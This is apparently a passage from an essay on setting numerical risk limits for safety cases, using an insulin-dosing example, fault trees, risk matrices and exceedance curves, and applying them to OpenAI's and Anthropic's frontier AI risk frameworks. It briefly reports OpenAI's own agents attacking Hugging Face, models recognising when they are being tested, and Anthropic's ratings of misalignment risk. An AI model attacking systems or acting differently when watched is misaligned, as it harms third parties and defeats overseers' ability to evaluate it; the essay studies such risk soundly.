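OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet these legal requirements, follows the European pattern. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model in the top cyber tier, for example, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for these categories and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework's rules for accepting risk refer to tiers, safety margins and "holistic judgment", but they give no figure for the acceptable level.

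Tiers are practical because a developer can test what a model can do before anyone is hurt, and crossing a threshold can lead to action. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in summer 2026. The pause followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence that a new model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's separate Preparedness Framework.

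OpenAI also reasons about capability in terms of an upper bound. It treats the result of a single round of tests as the least a model can do, and it has counted models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. But as Touzet and colleagues point out, capability is a source of risk, so it is only one input to a risk estimate. Two models in the same capability tier can pose very different risks if one is kept inside a laboratory and the other is on sale to anyone.

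In September 2026, OpenAI moved closer to the language of safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star", though it acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

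The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. They include better sandboxes (isolated computing environments), tamper-proof records of what agents do, and thresholds for blocking a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested. A safety case could cite these safeguards as evidence, but none of them is a limit on harm.

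OpenAI had introduced safety cases as one of its processes by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The test is sensible, but outsiders cannot use it to check a decision unless they know how much remaining risk is acceptable.

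### Anthropic's labels

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February and provides for regular Risk Reports. The latest is the *Risk Report* (2026) from August. The main claims in its section on misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, are in words rather than numbers. For example, the report says that expected harm from known misalignment "is low" and that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely".

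The reasoning behind these labels is close to a numerical safety case. As thezvi summarises it, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. It then splits each part of the risk into the probability of misalignment, the harm expected if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. If these quantities had numbers, one could multiply and add them, but a reader cannot tell from labels alone whether three "low" risks add up to a low one. Still, thezvi infers from the labels that the total cannot be "very low", because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low".

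The labels have risen over time:

- In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible".
- A later assessment by Anthropic kept "very low" but put the risk higher than before.
- In August 2026, the rating became "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports.

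The change is informative, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims pointed to "very low", and it chose "low" because it had become less certain. But readers cannot tell whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how far it is from a level at which Anthropic would stop.

A developer can set a limit on risk before it can estimate the risk. The hospitals could set a limit of 0.05 deaths a year before they had tested a single dose. A developer could likewise state how much expected harm it would accept, as some researchers propose, and then admit that it cannot yet show that its model meets the limit. The lack of good statistics on AI catastrophes is a respectable reason to prefer labels, since a made-up probability can mislead, as Compton's three in a million apparently did, but it justifies caution only about the estimate. Developers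 may also prefer labels partly because it would be awkward to admit that they cannot show they meet a limit.

### Who may set the limit

Setting any limit above zero means accepting some deaths, and the people who might die have usually not been asked. One objection is that a company that announces an acceptable chance of catastrophe is making a political choice for strangers, and that stating it as a number only makes it look technical. For this reason, Touzet and colleagues leave the level of tolerable risk to policymakers. In one arrangement they suggest, developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with a threshold that society has already set.

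Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, largely agrees, writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calling for democratically accountable standards instead. Until those exist, a company can revise its own limits. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. thezvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the laboratory will change the threshold or find another way around it.

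Outside review does not yet fill the gap. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the research organisation METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI values the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Even a fully independent reviewer could judge only whether the risk is as low as Anthropic claims, not whether that level is acceptable to everyone else.

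The reply to the political objection is that a company must decide how much risk to accept even if it refuses to name a limit. It accepts or rejects the risk a model poses when it releases the model or holds it back, so its decisions imply a limit. But outsiders cannot see that limit, and the company may apply a different one next month without noticing.

A similar argument arose in British nuclear regulation. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish its view of tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could discuss it. HSE did so in 1988, and its current ceilings derive from that document.

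The reply is a good argument for stating a limit, but it doesn't give a developer the right to choose that limit for everyone. A company's published limit is best treated as a proposal that people who don't profit from the product can challenge. Some already want to challenge the risks themselves. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking, led by their own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, and signed by more than 1,000 people. A limit in expected deaths would give Anthropic and its critics the same figure to argue about.

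### Deriving the insulin limit

The hospitals set their limit by comparison. They assume that if doctors and nurses worked out the same 200,000 doses a year by hand, dosing errors would cause 0.1 expected deaths, or one death every ten years. They require the new system to cause no more than half as many:

0.1 expected deaths a year × 0.5 = 0.05 expected deaths a year

Requiring half is a policy choice, but it leaves room for error in the figure for manual dosing. That figure is itself an estimate, and deaths from wrong doses are rare and easy to mistake for deaths from illness. A system exactly at the limit would be slightly safer than the staff if the true figure were 0.06, but more dangerous than the staff if it were 0.04, despite passing the test. The hospitals therefore need a figure for manual dosing that is unlikely to be too high, whereas the figure for the new system must be unlikely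 to be too low.

The hospitals write the limit into the safety case as 0.05, not as "half the risk of manual dosing", so that it doesn't rise as nurses lose practice at working out doses. They also add an ALARP condition. If the supplier offers a cheap cap on the dose the software can propose, the hospitals must install it even if the system already meets the limit.

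## Combining probability with severity

To compare the insulin system with a limit of 0.05 expected deaths a year, the hospitals have to turn a list of possible accidents into one number. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario then has a description, a probability p and a harm d. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the formula for expected harm, which multiplies p by d for each scenario and adds the results:

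expected harm = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

Suppose a lift has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of moving with its doors open, which would kill 0.1 people on average, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling, which would kill 3. The expected harm is 0.0001 + 0.00003 = 0.00013 deaths a year. If an event can happen several times a year, p is the expected number of times it happens in a year.

Kaplan and Garrick say that the scenarios should not overlap. Counting an accident twice makes the total too high, which uses up some of the risk limit unnecessarily but leaves an upper bound true, whereas forgetting an accident can make the bound false. Kaplan and Garrick therefore add a category called "other", with its own probability, for everything nobody has thought of. They point out that we always know that none of these scenarios has happened yet, because any that had would already be on the list. For a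 lift design that has run for millions of hours, this is good evidence that the probability of "other" is low, but for a new design it is almost no evidence.

### Average harm and typical harm

The same accident can have many outcomes. Someone who trips over a cable is usually unhurt but very occasionally dies. In *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments*, Tewari and Paiva (2022) sort incidents at industrial sites into six levels, from no injury to several deaths, and treat a near-miss as an incident that happened to cause no harm. The d in the formula has to be the average over all these outcomes.

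In the insulin system, the hospitals' evidence supports upper bounds of 2% on the share of dangerous doses that kill the patient and 8% on the share that cause serious injury. At least 90% do neither, so using the typical harm would give zero expected deaths however many dangerous doses patients received. The hospitals' bounds allow one dangerous dose a year to get past the nurses. Assuming that every such dose kills the patient gives 1 expected death a year, which is a valid upper bound but is 20 times the limit and too high to be useful. Using the average harm gives an upper bound of 0.02 expected deaths a year, which is within the limit.

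The average must also cover the same event as the probability it multiplies. A nurse is more likely to notice a tenfold overdose than a dose that is 50% too high, so the errors that nurses miss may be milder than dangerous proposals in general. But a nurse who is too busy to notice a wrong dose may also be too busy to notice that the patient has become confused. The 0.02 must therefore be the average for the wrong doses that nurses miss, on the wards where they miss them.

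To include injuries, the hospitals must decide how bad an injury is compared with a death. If they count a serious injury as 0.1 of a death:

- Deaths: 1 dangerous dose a year × 0.02 = 0.02
- Serious injuries: 1 dangerous dose a year × 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.008
- Total: 0.028 a year, measured in deaths

Tewari and Paiva use a similar scale, with six levels weighted 0, 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. A single death has a weight of 1,000, so the level just below it counts as a tenth of a death. They admit that the values are rather arbitrary. The insulin claim covers only deaths, so its bound stays at 0.02, but the hospitals also report a figure of 0.028, which includes permanent brain damage at a tenth of a death. This larger figure would stay within the limit of 0.05 as long as brain damage counted as no more than 0.375 of a death. A doctor who thinks permanent brain damage is half as bad as death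 would get 0.06 and might reject the system. However, the hospitals would then have to count injuries from manual dosing too, which would raise the limit.

### Medical devices and road vehicles

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971, also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Its official guidance, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), suggests splitting the probability into P1, the chance that someone is exposed to the hazard, and P2, the chance that the exposure then causes harm.

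The guidance gives the example of a live wire inside a medical device. The insulation cracks (0.01) and falls off (0.1), the user connects the device and turns it on (0.1), and the user takes off the cover (0.1). Multiplying these gives a P1 of 1 in 100,000. P2 is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death, so the chance of a death is 1 in 100 million. The three P2 values overlap because anyone who touches the wire gets a shock, so the 0.1 includes the people who die. A writer would have to separate the harms before adding them together.

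The split is useful when different experts know about each half. Engineers can find out how often insulation fails, and doctors know what 220 volts does to a heart. In the insulin example, P1 covers the software and the nurse, and P2 is the 0.02. Some practitioners dislike the split. In the online exchange *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), O'Leary calls it "pedagogical and not practical", and the guidance makes it optional.

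If a manufacturer can estimate only one of the two probabilities, the guidance allows it to set the other to 1. This keeps an upper bound valid, since no probability exceeds 1. When the accuracy of an estimate is in doubt, the guidance also suggests showing that the probability is no worse than a particular value, which is an upper bound. But it lists software failure among the cases where probability is hard to estimate. When a manufacturer can't estimate the probability at all, the guidance uses severity alone and tells the manufacturer to focus on preventing the hazardous situation. This may be sensible for designing software, but it doesn't produce a number to compare with 0.05.

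ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, uses scores instead. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, gives the example of a car's lights going out on a winding country road at night. Engineers score severity (how bad the injuries could be), exposure (how often drivers are in that situation) and controllability (whether the driver can still avoid injury). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that engineers add the three scores to find the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A total of 6 or less requires only ordinary quality management, 7 gives ASIL A, and each further point raises the level by one, up to ASIL D at 10.

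An engineer might give the lights 3 for severity, 3 for exposure and 3 for controllability, which makes 9, or ASIL C. Krisper describes the scales as logarithmic, with each step a multiple of the one below, so adding the scores can replace multiplying the underlying values. But the result depends on how well the steps are defined. Exposure rank 2 means a few times a year for "the great majority of drivers", while rank 3 means once a month or more for "an average driver", and it isn't obvious which rank fits six times a year. Krisper says that moving a borderline case from ASIL D to C can halve the development effort, so a manufacturer has an incentive to argue for the lower score.

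ISO 14971 can lead to a probability of harm, but an ASIL cannot because its three scores don't include the chance that the lights fail. The ASIL determines how hard engineers must work to make that failure rare. A safety case that reported "ASIL C" would still need a failure rate before anyone could compare the car's risk with a limit expressed in expected deaths.

### How a risk matrix misorders risks

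A risk matrix is a table with probability bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. Matrices are common; for example, Touzet and colleagues note that the UK's National Risk Register uses one to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

Krisper repeats Cox's example, which uses the matrix in an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both spills arguably fall in the "frequent" band. The matrix rates the first risk medium because an ounce is a negligible harm, and the second high because 10 pounds is a marginal or critical one. But the first machine spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. The matrix does not reflect this difference because its top frequency band includes both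 weekly events and events that happen 840 times a week.

A matrix can also misorder risks below its top band. Suppose it has one dividing line at a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 10 deaths, and rates a risk as low if it is under both lines and medium if it is over one of them. An accident with a 9 in 10,000 chance a year of killing 9 people is rated low, at 0.0081 expected deaths a year. An accident with an 11 in 10,000 chance a year of killing one person is rated medium, even though its expected deaths are about a seventh as high, at 0.0011 a year.

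In that pair, the more likely accident is also the milder one. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that when frequency and severity are related in this way, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. This matters in practice because small spills usually happen more often than large ones. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

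Ratings also can't be added. The ISO 14971 guidance gives an example scale on which "remote" means a probability from 1 in a million up to 1 in 100,000. If a device has 20 separate ways to kill a patient, each with a probability of 9 in a million, each is rated remote. Their combined probability is about 1.8 in 10,000, which is two bands higher.

Krisper would drop matrices, whereas Cox advises using them with caution and carefully explaining the judgements they contain. A matrix is a reasonable way to decide which scenarios to study first. A writer can also get a numerical bound from one by using the top edge of each band, so that "remote" becomes 1 in 100,000. This fails for the worst cells because, on the guidance's scale, "frequent" has no upper limit below certainty and the highest severity class is death, with no limit on the number of deaths.

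### When upper bounds may be multiplied

If one positive number is at most 5 and another is at most 3, their product is at most 15. Upper bounds on probability and severity can be multiplied for the same reason, provided that each bound assumes the earlier steps have happened. The hospitals need to bound how often the system proposes a dangerous dose, how often nurses miss a dangerous dose *that this system has proposed*, and the average number of deaths per dangerous dose that a nurse misses. They can't base the second bound on how often nurses miss errors in handwritten prescriptions.

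Writers often have only separate figures for each step. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, describes a method from the process industry that multiplies the frequency of an initial fault by the chance that each layer of protection fails. The method requires the layers to be independent of one another and of the fault. If one cause can make several layers fail at once, the product may be far too low, even when every separate figure is correct.

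Claims about added risk need more care because they subtract the harm without the system from the harm with it. The harm without the system therefore needs a *lower* bound, as with the hospitals' figure for manual dosing. Subtracting one upper bound from another does not give an upper bound on added risk, because the harm without the system may be far below its upper bound.

Each bound may also be wrong. If the hospitals have 95% confidence in each of three bounds, they cannot claim 95% confidence in the product. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the chances that each fails, here 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%. That leaves a guarantee of only 85%. To keep 95% overall, the hospitals divide the 5% among the three bounds and derive each one at 98.33% confidence:

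- Chance that any one bound fails: about 1.67%
- Chance that at least one of the three fails: at most 3 × 1.67% = 5%
- Confidence that all three hold, and so that the product holds: at least 95%

This rule does not require the errors to be independent. The sum is exact if no two bounds fail together, and too high if they sometimes do. Independent errors would give 95.08%, so the rule lowers the figure only slightly here. The rule is also slightly pessimistic because the product can still be a valid upper bound when one bound is a little too low, provided the others are high enough to compensate.

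The hospitals need not divide the 5% equally. They could give 4% to the nurses' error rate, if that is the hardest to measure, and 0.5% to each of the others. But each extra bound leaves less of the 5% for the rest. The figure of 0.028 that includes injuries depends on a fourth bound, the 8%, so with an equal split each bound would need 98.75% confidence. A safety case with ten scenarios of three steps each would need 99.83% for every bound. All the bounds must also use "confidence" in the same sense, because adding a statistical error rate to a degree of belief gives a number that is neither.

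### Three risks with the same product

Multiplying probability by severity gives the expected harm, but very different risks can have the same expected harm. Suppose a factory has three dangers, and its owner considers a cut finger 1/100,000 as bad as a death.

| Danger | How often | Harm each time, in deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut finger | 10 times a year | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
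| Single death | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Explosion | 1 in 10 million a year | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

Kaplan and Garrick think defining risk as probability times consequence is misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. They prefer to define it as "probability *and* consequence".

There is a good argument for treating at least the second and third dangers alike. Suppose the same 1,000 people live next to the factory, and the accident that kills one person is equally likely to kill any of them. Each resident then has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of dying in that accident, and the same chance of dying in the explosion. If the owner spends twice as much to prevent the explosion, the extra money could have saved more lives elsewhere.

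An explosion that kills 1,000 people may also destroy a town, including its school and fire brigade, and leave nobody to look after the survivors. A death count doesn't include these losses. The writer of a safety case could add them to the severity and still multiply it by the probability, which would give a higher estimate of risk, but few people would agree on how much to add.

The three rows also need very different evidence. The owner will know within a few months if workers cut their fingers 20 times a year instead of 10. If the chance of an explosion is really 1 in a million, the expected harm is ten times what the table gives, and the factory could run for a century without anyone finding out.

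### Exceedance curves

Kaplan and Garrick conclude that one number is not enough to describe a risk. They recommend a curve that gives, for each amount of harm, the probability of at least that much. Engineers call it an exceedance curve, or an FN curve when it plots the frequency (F) of accidents with at least N deaths. According to TU Delft, the nuclear industry introduced FN curves in the 1960s, and many industries now use them to display and limit risk.

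To draw one, the analyst lists the scenarios from the mildest to the most severe and adds up their probabilities from the bottom of the list. For the factory:

- At least 1,000 deaths: 1 in 10 million a year
- At least one death: 1 in 10,000 plus 1 in 10 million, or 1.001 in 10,000 a year
- At least a cut finger: just over 10 times a year

The result is a staircase, which Kaplan and Garrick smooth into a curve because a scenario such as "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. The area under the curve is the expected harm, so the curve keeps all the information in the product. For the factory, that area is 0.0003 deaths a year. Readers can also see from the curve that a third of this total comes from a single possible explosion.

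When there are two kinds of harm, the curve becomes a surface. For a 1,000-mile rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel, Kaplan and Garrick reproduce a table of the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation. That probability is about 1 in 85,000 for one person and the lowest dose listed, and about 1 in 230 million for 1,000 people and a dose a million times higher. If the hospitals published deaths and injuries in this form, readers could apply their own weights instead of the hospitals' 0.1.

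A single curve still doesn't show how unsure the analyst is about the probabilities, so Kaplan and Garrick ultimately propose a family of curves. A safety case can use just one curve from the top of the family, chosen so that, with a stated confidence, the true curve does not exceed it. If the writer derives that curve from several bounds, the bounds' chances of being wrong add up, as before.

### Heavy tails

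For some kinds of accident, the average harm depends mostly on very rare events. Statisticians call such harm heavy-tailed, and the usual example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible harm is 1, the probability that an accident causes a harm of at least x is 1/x^a, where a lower exponent a means a heavier tail. The mean harm is a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. It is 11 when a is 1.1 and 21 when a is 1.05.

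Lowering the exponent from 1.1 to 1.05 nearly doubles the average harm but leaves the median at about 1.9. An analyst would need records of roughly 2,000 accidents to tell the two exponents apart. At an exponent of 1.1, half of the average harm comes from the roughly 1 in 2,000 accidents with a harm of 1,000 or more. A record of 500 accidents has a 78% chance of containing none of these, and its average would then be much too low even if every entry were accurate.

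When the mean harm is infinite, the average never settles, however many accidents the analyst records, because eventually one is large enough to raise it again. This can happen even if every accident does finite harm. Touzet and colleagues list heavy tails and sparse data among the reasons developers should keep updating their models of AI risk. Updating helps when a tail is merely hard to measure, but when the mean is infinite, no finite upper bound on expected harm is true, and updating can't produce one.

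### Caps and separate limits

Real harm has a maximum, which makes the mean finite. A crash of a 40-seat coach can kill at most about 40 passengers, and no accident can kill more than about 8 billion people. The table gives the mean of the same Pareto distribution when any harm above a cap counts as equal to the cap.

| Exponent | No cap | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
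| 1.05 | 21 | 6.8 | 14.6 |
| 1 | Infinite | 7.9 | 23.8 |
| 0.9 | Infinite | 11.0 | 88.8 |

The low cap makes the four distributions look fairly similar because it leaves out most of what distinguishes them. If the cap is a real limit, such as the number of people within reach of an explosion, the bound is valid. If the writer chose it, they must state that the claim excludes harm above the cap. Some scales have a cap that is easy to miss. Tewari and Paiva give any incident with more than one death a weight of 10,000, ten times that of a single death. That may suit a maintenance site, but on this scale the factory explosion would count as 10 deaths instead of 1,000, and its expected harm would fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001.

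A safer way to handle the tail is to give catastrophes their own limit. Jahanian says that when a system's accidents vary in severity, an analyst can compare either the total expected harm with a total limit, or the frequency in each severity band with a limit for that band. Under a total limit, the factory's owner could prevent every cut finger, let the explosion become twice as likely, and report no change in total expected harm. A limit on the frequency of accidents with 1,000 or more deaths would catch this. HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more is such a limit, and is one point on an exceedance curve.

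A set of such limits reflects how much weight the regulator gives to disasters. If the regulator allows one death at 1 in 10,000 a year and makes the limit ten times stricter for every tenfold increase in deaths, it allows 1,000 deaths at 1 in 10 million a year and treats the two risks as equally bad. If it makes the limit a hundred times stricter at each step, it allows 1,000 deaths only at 1 in 10 billion a year. It has then decided that a death in a disaster matters more than a death in an accident that kills one person, and it should be ready to justify that decision to the families of people killed in single-death accidents.

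Tewari and Paiva mention another option from finance, conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of years. By expected deaths, the imaginary city's coaches were far safer than its taxis, at 0.4 a year against 5. But in the worst 1% of years, the coaches kill 40 people and the taxis about 12 (if taxi deaths are independent). This measure leaves out good years, so it is better used alongside expected harm than instead of it. It is also infinite whenever the mean loss is infinite.

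### Extreme harm at very low probability

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. That is 800 expected deaths a year, 16,000 times the hospitals' limit. Even a very small chance of extinction can therefore outweigh everything else in a safety case, though people disagree about whether it should.

One reason to accept the answer is that small probabilities add up. If developers could ignore any chance below 1 in a million, 1,000 of them could each release a system like this one without breaking the rule. Together, those systems would create a chance of extinction of about 1 in 10,000 a year.

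Homeland Security Newswire's opinion piece *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* takes the opposite view. It argues that existential framing "distorts the arithmetic" because almost any sacrifice seems tolerable when the alternative is extinction. We can infer little about how likely an outcome is from how bad it would be, and the piece argues that probability should decide the matter.

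That objection is convincing when the probability is a guess. If someone changes the 1 in 10 million to 1 in a trillion, the expected deaths fall from 800 to 0.008, well within the hospitals' limit. If no evidence favours one figure over the other, the product mainly reflects who picked the number. But a developer with the burden of proof cannot just pick the smaller one. If its evidence supports a bound of 1 in 10 million and nothing lower, the bound on expected deaths is 800.

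Taken alone, this reasoning could block almost anything, since it is hard to prove that a new technology has less than a 1 in a trillion chance of ending the world. A critic of nuclear power made a similar argument, that no analysis of reactors could be trusted because it would always miss some scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick replied that any analysis of the alternatives to reactors would miss some too, so missing scenarios alone can't decide between the options. A regulator that refuses to allow an AI system also takes a risk, because the system might have helped to stop a pandemic.

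The newswire piece offers the Los Alamos physicists who studied atmospheric ignition as a model. They treated the severity of the outcome as a reason to calculate whether it could happen, which suggests a better use for severity than multiplying it by a guessed probability. An AI developer with an extinction scenario on its list should likewise give it a separate limit and a specific argument for why it cannot happen or how rare it must be. If the developer added it to the same total as dosing errors, the conclusion of the whole safety case would depend on one unsupported number.

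## Dividing the limit among scenarios and safeguards

Nobody can check directly whether the insulin system causes more than 0.05 expected deaths a year, because a system at that limit would kill one patient every twenty years on average. But the hospitals can count dangerous proposals and test how many of them nurses catch. To use these measurements, they have to turn the limit on deaths into limits on events that happen often enough to observe.

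The hospitals start by listing the scenarios that could kill a patient. Each scenario gets a share of the limit, another share covers unlisted scenarios, and the total must not exceed the limit. The hospitals then turn each scenario's share into a target for every step in it, such as a wrong proposal or a missed check.

Shares are easy to add up wrongly when scenarios cover different amounts of use. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, consider an aircraft that steers itself along the ground. It may run off the side of the runway at most once in a million taxiing operations. They suppose that 10% of operations take place at dusk, on a wet runway and in poor visibility, and for these they allow one overrun in 100,000. That uses up the whole limit:

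- 1 million operations × 10% = 100,000 in these conditions
- 100,000 operations × 1 in 100,000 = 1 overrun

The other 900,000 operations would have to produce no overruns. Denney and Pai offer the figures only as an illustration, but a writer who treated ten equally common sets of conditions this way would allow ten overruns per million operations. A rate of 1 in a million for every set would keep the total within the limit. To allow more overruns on wet runways, the writer would have to allow fewer on dry ones.

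### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the harm, which engineers call the top event, and works back to its causes. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) trace such methods to American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. They report that an early calculation for the Apollo moon landings gave such a low chance of success that NASA avoided numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up these methods after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) became the leading guide.

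The tree joins causes with "or" where any one of them is enough, and with "and" where all of them must happen. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a pipe that carries water through two valves. If the harm is that no water arrives, "or" joins three possible causes: the source is dry, one valve blocks the flow, or the other does. If the harm is that water arrives when it shouldn't, the source must release water *and* both valves must let it through. The same pipe gives a different tree for each harm, so the writer has to define the harm before drawing the tree.

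Analysts work backwards from a failure one step at a time to avoid missing causes. If a lamp doesn't light, for example, someone who jumps straight to "no power reaches the lamp" will overlook a broken bulb.

For "or", the probabilities are added, which gives a valid upper bound however the causes are connected. For "and", the probability of one failure is multiplied by the probability of the other *given that the first has happened*. Suppose a lift moves with its doors open if the door switch sticks and a backup brake also fails, or if a mechanic leaves in a wire that bypasses both:

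- Switch sticks (1 in 1,000 a year) and the brake then fails (1 in 100): 1 in 100,000 a year
- Mechanic leaves the wire in: 1 in 50,000 a year
- Either: 3 in 100,000 a year

The wire fault is much rarer than a stuck switch, but it accounts for two thirds of the risk because it needs no second failure. The smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event are called minimal cut sets. Here there are two: the wire fault alone, and the stuck switch together with the brake failure. Large trees can have over a million of these sets, and software may drop any with a probability below, say, 1 in a trillion. A million dropped sets could add up to nearly 1 in a million, so an upper bound needs an allowance for them.

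An event tree runs forwards from the first thing that goes wrong, through a series of yes-or-no questions. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases an AI model that can write convincing phishing messages. The questions are whether anyone adapts it for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attacks reach critical infrastructure. Each path through the answers has its own outcome, from minor disruption to widespread power failure, which makes it easy to assign each path a severity. Engineers often use an event tree to lay out the sequence and a fault tree to find how likely each safeguard in it is to fail.

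The probability of a path includes, as a factor, the failure rate of every safeguard that fails along it. In Denney and Pai's example, emergency braking is the last safeguard once the aircraft has strayed from the centre line. When the operator relaxes it so that it works about 96% of the time and fails about 4% of the time, the chance of an overrun rises tenfold, from about 2.4 in 100,000 to 2.4 in 10,000.

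### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards assumes that the safeguards are independent, so the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that, at the other extreme, one safeguard fails whenever the other does. Without evidence about how the lift's switch and brake fail together, the writer can't claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for the pair, which is the rate for the switch alone.

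A common cause is a single fault or condition that defeats several safeguards at once. The NASA handbook's examples include check valves installed backwards and never tested afterwards, and several valves left in the wrong position after maintenance. Identical safeguards are especially vulnerable to common causes. Suppose each of two identical sensors fails once in 1,000 uses. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million uses. But if 1 in 20 of each sensor's failures comes from a cause that disables both, they fail together at least once in 20,000 uses, or 50 times as often. A third identical sensor would hardly help, because the same cause would probably disable it too.

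People can also make failures dependent. Touzet and colleagues point out that a phishing attacker learns from the first 100 failed attempts when designing the next. A model that treats the attempts as independent would underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. Touzet and colleagues find that published efforts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependence.

In the insulin system, the hospitals rely on nurses to miss at most 1 dangerous proposal in 20. Suppose that figure came from nurses checking doses written by doctors, whose mistakes they see every week. The software is wrong so rarely that a nurse may come to trust it and stop checking carefully. If nurses then miss half the errors:

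- 200,000 proposals × 1 in 10,000 = 20 dangerous proposals a year
- 20 × 1 in 2 = 10 dangerous doses given
- 10 × 0.02 deaths = 0.2 expected deaths a year

The bound has risen from 0.02 to 0.2, four times the limit for the whole system, although the software is no worse. A more accurate version of it might even make the nurses less careful.

A careful nurse can miss an error too, if the check relies on the same information as the software. If a patient's record gives the wrong weight, the software may propose a dose for that weight, and a nurse who works out the dose from the same record will agree with it. Weighing the patient again would make the check independent of the recorded weight. The hospitals should therefore measure the nurses' miss rate on ordinary wards after months of use, or use a much higher figure than 1 in 20.

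### A stopped car ahead

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked out in *The missing link* how bounds pass from lower claims to higher ones in an argument about the part of an automated car that detects nearby objects. They had noticed a gap in earlier safety case templates. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues' templates include sample claims about crashes per million miles and about how often a detector recognises traffic lights, but do not show how the detector's mistakes affect the number of crashes.

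Salay and colleagues set an upper bound on crashes caused by the detector and divide this "risk budget" among hazardous patterns. Each pattern is a driving situation together with the detection errors that could turn it into a crash. They define the patterns so that none overlap, which allows the shares to be added, and they include a residual share for everything else. They assume that the rest of the car works as designed, so brake failures would need a share outside this budget.

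They work through one pattern, in which the car approaches a stopped vehicle, then no longer detects it and stops braking. They tested an existing detector on laser scans recorded on clear summer days in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. The detector processes ten scans, or frames, a second, and the car travels at up to 40 km/h.

The calculation starts with the number of missed frames that could cause a crash. In the worst case, a braking interruption of 0.48 seconds, or about five frames, is enough. The car's software keeps tracking a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash requires at least 14 missed frames. The longest approach lasts 55 frames.

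| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Vehicle ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that rate, at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames, at that bound | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

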